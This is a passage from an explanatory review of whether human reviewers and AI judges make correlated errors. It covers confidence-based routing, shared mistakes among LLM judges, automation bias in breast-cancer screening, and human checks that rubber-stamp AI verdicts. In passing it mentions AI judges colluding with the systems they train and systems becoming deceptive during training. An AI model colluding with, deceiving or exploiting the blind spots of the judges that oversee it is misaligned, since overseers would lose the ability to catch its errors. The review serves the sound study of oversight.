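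The improvement over the AI alone was about 30 sentences out of 1,918. It was statistically significant, but Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to inflate the result. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. A range of values below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the exact threshold was not critical.

Routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell faster than people's as its confidence dropped. But even on the low-confidence sentences, where people had the advantage, their errors were linked to the AI's. When a new group of raters judged these sentences without help, they were right 71.3 percent of the time where the AI was right, but only 61.5 percent where it was wrong. (The first figure matches the majority score above by coincidence.)

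Members of the group have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. In *Sampura Research human AI complementarity for alignment* (2026), they predict that people will have complementary strengths "for many years to come", which fits their results. They also call trusted human oversight "an uncorrelated layer of defense", which is a stronger claim than their results support.

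Accuracy also counts misses and false alarms equally, although the difference matters in layered review. This kind of routing uses only one verdict for each sentence. The experiment shows that people and the AI were each better on different sentences, but it doesn't show that an item is safe when both approve it.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it handled badly itself. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each of the ten conditions. Eight forms showed various parts of the AI's output: search results, selected quotations (the evidence), reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth showed a short debate, with one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

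The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of the conditions.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Clearly worse |
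| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with evidence clearly improved overall accuracy. Reasoning and a verdict together helped most when the AI was right, but they also led raters to accept its mistakes. The AI was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Experiments on automation bias, discussed later, directly test this tendency to follow the AI. Debate avoided the problem, but raters may have ignored it, as it involved twice as much text as any other form of assistance.

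Showing raters only the AI's evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong; the small rise from 61.5 to 64.0 percent could have been due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion. The AI searched for the evidence, but raters still had to reach their own verdicts.

A further study collected enough ratings from people who were shown evidence to take majority votes. With 264 raters, the majority was right on 84.5 percent of the low-confidence sentences. Routing those sentences to people gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent using the first round's unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues accept that practice may have contributed to the improvement, since the study was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds.

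In the next round, unassisted raters from the same pool individually scored 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent, possibly because of practice. Routing low-confidence sentences to them gave 90.3 percent accuracy, and adding evidence made almost no difference, at 90.5 percent. Showing raters the full output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent.

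The benefit of evidence probably faded because practised raters needed it less. They may have learned to find good sources themselves, although the experiment did not test this. A separate study in which raters could earn a bonus for accuracy is consistent with this explanation. Where the AI was wrong, the bonus raised unassisted accuracy from about 61 to 67 percent. With the bonus, evidence no longer gave a clear overall advantage, but raters still followed wrong verdicts. All the forms of assistance also made raters slower. The later round is probably a better guide than the first for a platform whose moderators have years of experience.

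### The errors that people never see

Like any escalation triggered by doubt, routing by confidence leaves the model's confident errors unreviewed.

Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125, more than half, were above the threshold, so people never reviewed them. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5 percent. The best result was 91.3 percent, and people had no chance to correct about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

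Obfuscated content could make the gap larger. Agreement among 50 runs of one model shows how often the model reaches the same verdict, and a model can be consistently wrong. If clinical vocabulary makes false advice look credible in one run, it will probably do so in most of them, and the confidence score will be high.

Replacing the AI's verdicts with human ones on the sentences above the threshold would have added more errors than it removed. The figures imply that the human majority was right about 82 percent of the time on those sentences, against about 92 percent for the AI. Letting people object as a second layer might have caught some of the 125 errors, but it would also have produced many objections to correct verdicts. The number caught would depend on how many of the AI's errors people would also have missed, and the averages are compatible with people catching all 125 or none.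 Routing loses nothing on errors that people would have missed too, but an organisation that never checks the confident items cannot tell how many such errors there are.

Later work directed by Rishub Jain, a lead author of the fact-checking study, confirms that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. Xu and colleagues tried several routing rules on a wider range of tasks. GPT-5-mini was 19 percentage points more accurate than people on these tasks, though on 8.9 percent of items the model was wrong and people were right. The best rule raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On the tasks about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

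In a larger test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that people caught some errors that models made confidently. Some of its tasks asked whether a household robot should carry out an unsafe instruction. One routing rule, which chose between the human's and the model's verdict, measured the model's confidence by agreement among five of its answers and settled ties in the model's favour. On these tasks, unanimous wrong answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overrode 39 correct human verdicts, and those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash overrode 18.

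Supporters of the complementarity view do not deny the problem. Jain and colleagues reply that work can be divided by any method that finds items on which people do better, not only by confidence. Xu and colleagues propose training probes on the model's internal activity to detect when it is confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues concede that routing by confidence may keep confident errors from reaching people, and suggest using those items to test giving people evidence without a verdict. They also tried probes and other internal signals on a smaller model, but none consistently beat the better of the person and the model.

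## The case that people and models share their mistakes

If people who work separately still make the same mistakes, keeping two reviewers apart is not enough to make their errors independent. A language model trained on human writing may then have learned some of those mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs

The classic evidence that people share mistakes is a software experiment in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million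 more and compared its output with a trusted reference program's.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 percent. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain them.

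One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and 0 degrees if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed on every input where the second did, so its coverage for this fault was zero.

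About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This fits the students' answers about what they had found most difficult, which were surprisingly similar. Alternatively, programmers may catch their individual slips in testing, leaving mostly misconceptions that they share. If that is also true of reviewers, training could make each of them more accurate while making their remaining errors more alike.

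Algirdas Avizienis, who advocated running several versions of a program side by side, and some of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that its student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

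Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested for independence. A group led by a NASA researcher, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and again found that failures were not independent.

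The tenfold excess of shared failures is a counterexample to the idea that people who never confer will fail independently. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied, so the figure is not an estimate for content review.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 percent of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most questions had nine wrong answers, and models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the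 time, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance.

The rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong differs from the joint-miss rate, because it ignores how common such questions are. It also reflects that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But it matters when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the rest, which gave weaker models too much credit because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

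Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often in these cases, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance, so high agreement alone means little. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

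similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The calculation uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because better models tended to be more similar to the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

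They also found that models became more similar as they became more capable. This could be the effect that Knight and Leveson suggested for programmers, in which individual mistakes may disappear first and leave the shared ones. Joint misses need not become more frequent, since more capable models make fewer mistakes overall, but a second model would catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

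### When every judge agrees

If models share errors, even unanimous agreement among them can be misleading. Kohli gave the panel worth about 2.2 effective votes, made up of nine AI judges, pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent judges would all be wrong on less than one item on average. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

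Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, and the two judges with the most correlated errors came from Anthropic and Google.

A panel with correlated errors can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked labels for product descriptions with 21 judges, made by giving seven models three prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 effective votes, close to Kohli's figure. Yet the majority verdict was more accurate than any single judge, whereas Kohli's best judge did about as well as the panel or better. An expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none of them.

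The kind of item probably explains much of the difference. A product title usually makes it clear whether a laptop stand is silver, while Kohli took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. The audit's finding of no errors in 100 verdicts is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, and it covered only verdicts that matched the label from the program that generated the data. Obfuscated content does not closely resemble either set, because its fault is definite but hard to see.

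AI judges can also share errors with each other while agreeing well with people overall. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from different cultures, two AI judges agreed with human markers about as closely as the markers agreed with each other, but the judges had about two-thirds of their errors in common. Both judges accepted 9.0 percent of the answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected.

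### A judge built differently

A judge that works differently might have different blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three ordinary AI judges, which reason before answering. All five applied the same rubrics, or lists of criteria, to material such as learners' essays and chatbot replies.

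Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items, 84 errors per model, and looked up the three AI judges' verdicts on them. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev, TypeSafe's model, in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0 percent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5 percent. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be about 50 percent for Jev and 48 percent for Decider. Rao and Callison-Burch based these rates on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating.

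Errors like these limit how much escalation by confidence can help. In simulations, escalating from a decision model to an AI judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those items. Rao and Callison-Burch list other possible causes, including rating conventions missing from the rubrics, overly literal reading, reluctance to give top marks, and shared training. Their data cannot separate these causes. Shared training is plausible for the Decider at least, because its developers' code uses labels from a model closely related to one of the three AI judges.

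### Changing the model family

Organisations that want independent AI judges often choose models from different families, meaning different developers' lines of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 models from five families and claims from five datasets. They read the models' answers and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true.

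With one type of probe, pairs of models from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.36 and jointly accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims. For pairs from different families, the correlation fell to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 for same-family pairs and 0.35 for different-family pairs, while the share that both models accepted was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

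Pairing models from different families helps little because correlated errors account for only about half of the joint misses. The rest come from each model's own miss rate, which changing the family does not lower. Joint misses ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they shared a family. On average, the second model caught only about two-fifths of what the better one missed.

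Counting joint misses normally requires knowing which claims are false, and a platform seldom knows this for new content. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that works without this knowledge. It uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the joint-miss rate.

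Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check finds 6 joint misses. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. If both models flip the same pair, each is consistent and they agree, so their verdicts look exactly like those of two models that are right.

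After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check found between 30 and 78 percent of the models' joint misses, depending on the dataset. It is least informative about consistent models, and if one of the two models never contradicts itself, the check finds none of the errors they share.

The same logic would work for a person and a model. But a person who saw both claims together would notice the contradiction, so the claims would have to appear far apart in the queue. Someone would also have to write a clear opposite for each claim, which is hard when the claim is vague.

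### From models to people

People and models might share mistakes partly because of how models learn. If a false belief is common in the human writing a model first learns from, the model may absorb it, and a person who holds the same belief will not correct it. Later training on human preferences can also pass on the raters' oversights and tastes.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest that changing the model family may help so little because of popular misconceptions and misleading surface cues. Their results support this only weakly. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of common false beliefs, pairs of models jointly accepted 21.0 percent of the false claims in their answers, compared with 13.3 percent across all five datasets. But the figure was almost as high, 20.7 percent, on a dataset that tests whether one text follows from another, which has no special connection with popular beliefs.

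The training argument is strongest for mistakes that most writers make. Human writing also contains many corrections, and a model trained on it may know things that a crowd rater doesn't, such as facts from medical textbooks the rater hasn't read.

Dung and Mai provide some indirect support. They considered seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which such techniques could fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and a version in which an AI judge supplies the feedback differed on only one condition, that an AI judge might collude with the system in training. Both techniques could fail if, for example, judging an answer is not much easier than producing one, or if the system becomes deceptive early in training. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore left most of the weaknesses in place.

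Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as highly exploratory. Two reviewers can also be vulnerable to the same condition without missing the same items. Some techniques in their table complement each other. For example, debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, shares only one clear failure condition with editing a model's internal representations.

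### The same instructions and the same evidence

Two reviewers trained in completely different ways may still make the same mistakes if they work from the same instructions and evidence. If the rubric leaves out an important rule, neither reviewer knows to apply it. Nor can they check a claim against its source if neither can see that source.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested AI judges at three levels of capability, with and without the source document. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound items accepted and the share of faulty items rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, no judge scored above 0.587, and the most capable did hardly better than the least. With it, every judge scored at least 0.775. The same limit should apply to people, since a rater who cannot see a patient's records cannot check whether a discharge summary matches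 them. This cause of shared failure is easier to remove than shared training, because an organisation can give its reviewers the document.

A shared bias can also increase a review system's confidence without adding information. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, imagine a person or model who is asked to pick the better of two answers and picks the longer one, although it is worse. Later reviewers who also favour long answers then confirm the choice. Yang and colleagues mention answer order and a common interface as other possible sources of shared bias.

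With invented numbers, suppose that a reviewer confirms 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones. If reviewers err independently, each confirmation multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 90/30, or 3:

odds after k confirmations = starting odds × 3ᵏ

If each confirmation triples the odds that a label is correct, three confirmations raise even odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. But if a shared preference for length leads reviewers to confirm 90 percent of wrong labels as well as 90 percent of correct ones, each confirmation multiplies the odds by 90/90, or 1. The probability that the label is correct then stays at 50 percent, however many reviewers approve it.

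Yang and colleagues prove that a system that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when its checks share a bias. They also identify conditions under which asking for a new label, instead of checking the existing one again, can reveal the problem. Their proof assumes a shared bias, so it does not show how often people and AI judges have one.

### The missing comparison

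Most of these data compare models with models, and Knight and Leveson compared people with people. Neither comparison shows how much the mistakes of people and models overlap, since errors can be highly correlated within each group and still differ between the groups.

Some evidence suggests that people and models share fewer mistakes than two models do. In the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the error scores of a person and a network were much less correlated than those of two networks. Kohli estimated that panels of people judging the same sentences would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. That estimate is rough because it treats all the people as interchangeable.

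Several of the studies also use human judgment as the standard of correctness. Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with most of the 100 people, so a mistake that most people shared with the models would have counted as a right answer. Rao and Callison-Burch also use human ratings, so their study has the same problem. Such data cannot be used to measure how often models share the mistakes of the people who set the standard. They do show models agreeing with each other against people, which is closer to what the complementarity view predicts.

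Whether people and models share mistakes therefore needs its own test, using faults that researchers know about independently, for instance because they planted them. The researchers could then compare the overlap in mistakes between a person and a model with the overlap between two people and between two models.

To find the cause, Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving their rubrics to untrained human readers. If the readers made the same errors as the AI judges, a likely explanation would be that the rubrics leave out rating conventions, although a habit that both had picked up from human writing could produce the same result. Giving other readers and judges a rubric that states the conventions would help distinguish the two explanations.

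## The case that the review procedure decides

A test with planted faults could measure how often a particular person and a particular model miss the same items. On the procedural view, the result would hold only for the procedure tested. The reviewers' independence would depend on the procedure, so an organisation could create or destroy it without changing either reviewer.

Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where people used computer support long before language models existed. A specialist, called a reader, examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A program marks areas that may show cancer. The comparison is useful because some cancers are hard to see and because doctors usually find out later who had cancer, while content reviewers seldom get such clear answers.

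### Two models of assisted reading

Strigini and colleagues, whose cancer-screening example appeared earlier, described two ways for a reader and a program to work together. In parallel detection, the reader searches the images alone, then looks at the program's marks, and examines everything that either of them found. The pair can miss a cancer in two ways. Both may overlook the signs, or at least one may notice them and the reader may then judge them harmless:

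P(miss) = P(both overlook the signs) + P(at least one notices them, but the reader misjudges them)

As an invented example, suppose the reader overlooks the signs of 20 percent of cancers, the program overlooks 10 percent, and the reader misjudges 10 percent of the signs that either of them spots. Alone, the reader overlooks 20 percent of cancers and misjudges a tenth of the other 80 percent, missing 28 percent in total. If the two overlook signs independently, together they overlook only 2 percent. The reader misjudges a tenth of the other 98 percent, so the pair misses 11.8 percent.

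Strigini and colleagues doubted that real readers work this way. Noticing a sign and judging it are hard to separate, and a reader may judge a sign differently depending on whether the program marked it. They therefore proposed a second model, sequential review, in which the program goes first and the reader considers the images and the marks together:

P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine right) · P(machine right) + P(person fails | machine wrong) · P(machine wrong)

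Here "machine right" means the program marked the cancer, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula holds however the program affects the reader, because the two conditional probabilities already include any such effect.

In the invented example, a reader who ignores the absence of a mark misses 10 percent of the marked cancers and 28 percent of the unmarked ones. The total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 28 = 11.8 percent, as before. If the reader instead treats an unmarked image as probably healthy, and so misses 60 percent of the unmarked cancers, the total rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 percent, although the program and the reader's unaided skill are the same.

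This is still far better than the 28 percent that the reader would miss alone. Whether it stays better depends on how often the program is wrong:

| Program misses | Reader alone misses | With program, not influenced | With program, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 36% | 28% | 16.5% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 19% | 35% |

The influenced reader would do better without the program if its miss rate were above 36 percent. If an AI judge misses obfuscated content more often than plain content, showing its verdict first is riskiest for obfuscated content, even if the procedure works well overall.

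The difference between the two conditional probabilities shows how much the reader's result depends on the program's. In Strigini and colleagues' illustrative figures, readers miss 14 percent of easy cancers when the program is right and 18 percent when it is wrong, a difference of 4 percentage points. For difficult cancers, they miss 40 and 90 percent, a difference of 50 points. Improving the program on difficult cancers therefore did more good in their example than improving it on easy ones.

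The program in the example misses 10.4 percent of all cancers, and readers' miss rate is on average 8.6 points higher when the program misses a cancer than when it marks it correctly. Combining those two averages predicts that readers will miss 17.5 percent of cancers. They actually miss 18.9 percent, because the program fails most often on the cancers where its failure most increases the readers' miss rate. Even with a perfect program, readers would miss 16.6 percent, the share they miss when the marks are correct, unless they changed too.

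A large difference could arise because some cases in a group are harder than others, so it does not prove that the program influenced readers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how readers judge the same cases without the program.

### Hard cases or a misleading silence

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), centers on that comparison. An earlier British trial had found no average effect of a commercial program on readers' accuracy, but it included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. The new study used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, chosen so that the program had missed 20 of the cancers. It had made no marks on 9 of those 20 and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11.

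Twenty readers judged the cases with the program's output available. They recalled 52 percent of the cancers, compared with 76 percent for readers using the program in the earlier trial. The researchers then recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the output.

| Program's output | Cancers | Recalled by readers who saw the output | Recalled by readers who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
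| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Made no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The first group's results alone could not show why readers did so badly on the unmarked cancers. Readers in the second group, who did not see the program's output, recalled 90 percent of the cancers it had marked but only 46 percent of those it had left unmarked, so many of the cancers the program missed were also hard for readers to detect. Difficulty cannot explain the further drop to 21 percent in the first group, because both groups judged the same images.

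Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the images. After six experienced readers re-examined the images, Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers as probably undetectable. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, the gap was still 33 versus 54 percent.

The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, which weakens the comparison. They could not have, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers in one group may have been more skilled or more willing to recall patients. Qualifications are an unlikely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers who saw the output were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 who did not see it.

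The table also shows that readers who saw the output recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 points, though this could be chance. If that gap reflects a general difference between the groups, it leaves 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers unexplained, but only 4 of the 13 points on cancers with misplaced marks. The evidence that the output influenced readers is therefore much stronger for unmarked cancers than for those with misplaced marks.

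The groups may also have differed in how readily they recalled women. Readers who saw the output recalled 10 percent of healthy women, and those who didn't see it recalled 14 percent. If the readers without the output had kept the same average skill, as measured by the signal detection statistic d′, but recalled only 10 percent of healthy women, they would have found about 60 percent of the cancers. This difference could therefore account for roughly half of the overall gap between 52 and 68 percent. But the readers with the output may have been reluctant to recall women because they saw so many unmarked images.

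Having the same people judge every case both ways avoids the problem of unequal groups. The earlier British trial did this, with 50 readers each judging 180 cases with and without the program, at least a week apart. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data and found that the average effect of zero combined two opposite effects. With the program, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

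Povyakalo and colleagues divided the cancers into easier and harder, and the readers into better and weaker, after seeing the data. They call the analysis exploratory, and six readers is a small sample. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the program influenced the readers. The best readers are the most likely to catch what a program misses, so following it would reduce their detection the most.

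The experiment also suggests a limit to the procedural view. Readers who never saw the output still missed 54 percent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 79 percent for readers who did. Even if seeing the output caused the whole difference, hiding it would have prevented fewer than a third of the misses among readers who saw it.

### Why people follow a machine

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots in simulated flights, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) recount in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite better evidence against it. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told students that an automated aid was imperfect and that all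 the other instruments were completely reliable. Many students followed the aid even when the other instruments contradicted it.

The usual explanation is complacency, and the usual remedy is training. The 2009 paper argues that this is too simple, and describes three other ways in which a program's silence can lead to a miss:

- The reader stops searching too early.
- The reader finds a suspicious area but counts the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless, although the program's designers never meant the marks as a diagnosis.
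- The reader comes to demand stronger signs before recalling anyone without a prompt.

Too many false prompts can also cause misses by using up the time and attention that a full search requires, even if the reader does not trust the program at all.

It can even be sensible to take the absence of a mark as a sign that an image is healthy. In each of the earlier trial's three sets of cases, only one or two of the unmarked images showed cancer, and 6 to 11 were healthy. In the 2004 study, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers who saw the program's output had all taken part in the earlier trial, and nobody told them that the program would now miss far more cancers. A content moderator who has learned that an AI judge rarely misses anything would be in much the same position when a new kind of coded language appeared.

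More recent experiments have found similar effects with newer and simulated systems. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the prompts. The same readers worked both ways, so a difference between groups cannot explain the result.

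Another experiment tested errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The experimenters first showed ten correct suggestions to establish trust, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. These results show that even experts can be swayed. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because the experiment built up trust first and made errors far more common than they are in clinical systems.

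Training may not be enough to stop wrong AI suggestions from misleading reviewers. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

Human advice can cause the same problem. The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether experimenters attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Two moderators who can see each other's verdicts may therefore also lose much of their independence.

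Working with AI might also change how people perform without it. Doctors at four Polish clinics found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before the clinics introduced AI support and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because it is a simple before-and-after comparison over a few months and the patients may have differed. If the effect is real, hiding the AI's verdict from some reviewers would not fully restore their earlier skill.

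### The Swedish trial

The program in the 2004 study is long out of date, and screening with modern AI has done well in a large randomised trial. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), included about 106,000 Swedish women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. For the other half, an AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

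Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women, so the gain did not come from recalling more people. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

The trial's result does not contradict the experiments on automation bias. The trial compared two complete procedures and did not show how radiologists behaved when the AI missed a cancer. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer, but gained more from the AI's correct marks than they lost this way. In the sequential formula, a more accurate program makes the "machine wrong" term smaller, whatever the reader does when the program fails.

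Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, are the closest thing to a count of joint misses. Some were visible at screening but everyone missed them, and others grew later. The trial found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The uncertainty ranges from 35 percent fewer with AI to 18 percent more, so the trial gives no sign that AI support increased interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduced them.

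The same kind of support can lead to fewer detections in another setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations in pairs, with a discussion to reach agreement. Half of the examinations showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists found 75 percent of the cancers instead of 81 percent. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, but found 16 that they had missed. They also correctly cleared 86 percent of the healthy cases instead of 67 percent.

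These results imply that the radiologists' d′, which measures their ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. They also became more reluctant to recall women. Whether the AI looks harmful or helpful therefore depends on whether one counts only missed cancers or measures only d′. Which matters more depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The sample is also very unlike ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

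Other researchers have hidden the AI's results from the human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination and could not take the absence of an AI flag as reassurance. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This procedure did better than conventional reading.

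### Human layers that are partly a model

Some organisations have a person check an AI judge's verdict and count the person's approval as a second opinion. *Machine Bullshit*, a study of language models' indifference to truth, allows a rough comparison of that procedure with independent rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to look for four faults in chatbot answers, including vague wording and unsupported claims. To validate the judge, they first asked 1,200 people to look for the same faults without seeing its verdicts. Ten people rated each combination of answer and fault.

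The majority of raters agreed with the judge in 70 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the fault. The researchers then showed the judge's verdicts and reasoning to 300 other people and asked whether they agreed. These people individually agreed in 89 to 96 percent of cases, and the majority agreed in every case.

The first study checked 30 answers for four faults each, giving 120 verdicts. Based on the published percentages, the majority of independent raters disagreed with the judge on about 26 of them. In the second study, also of 30 answers, the majority never disagreed with the judge. If human review is meant to catch the judge's mistakes, the second procedure would have caught none, however many there were.

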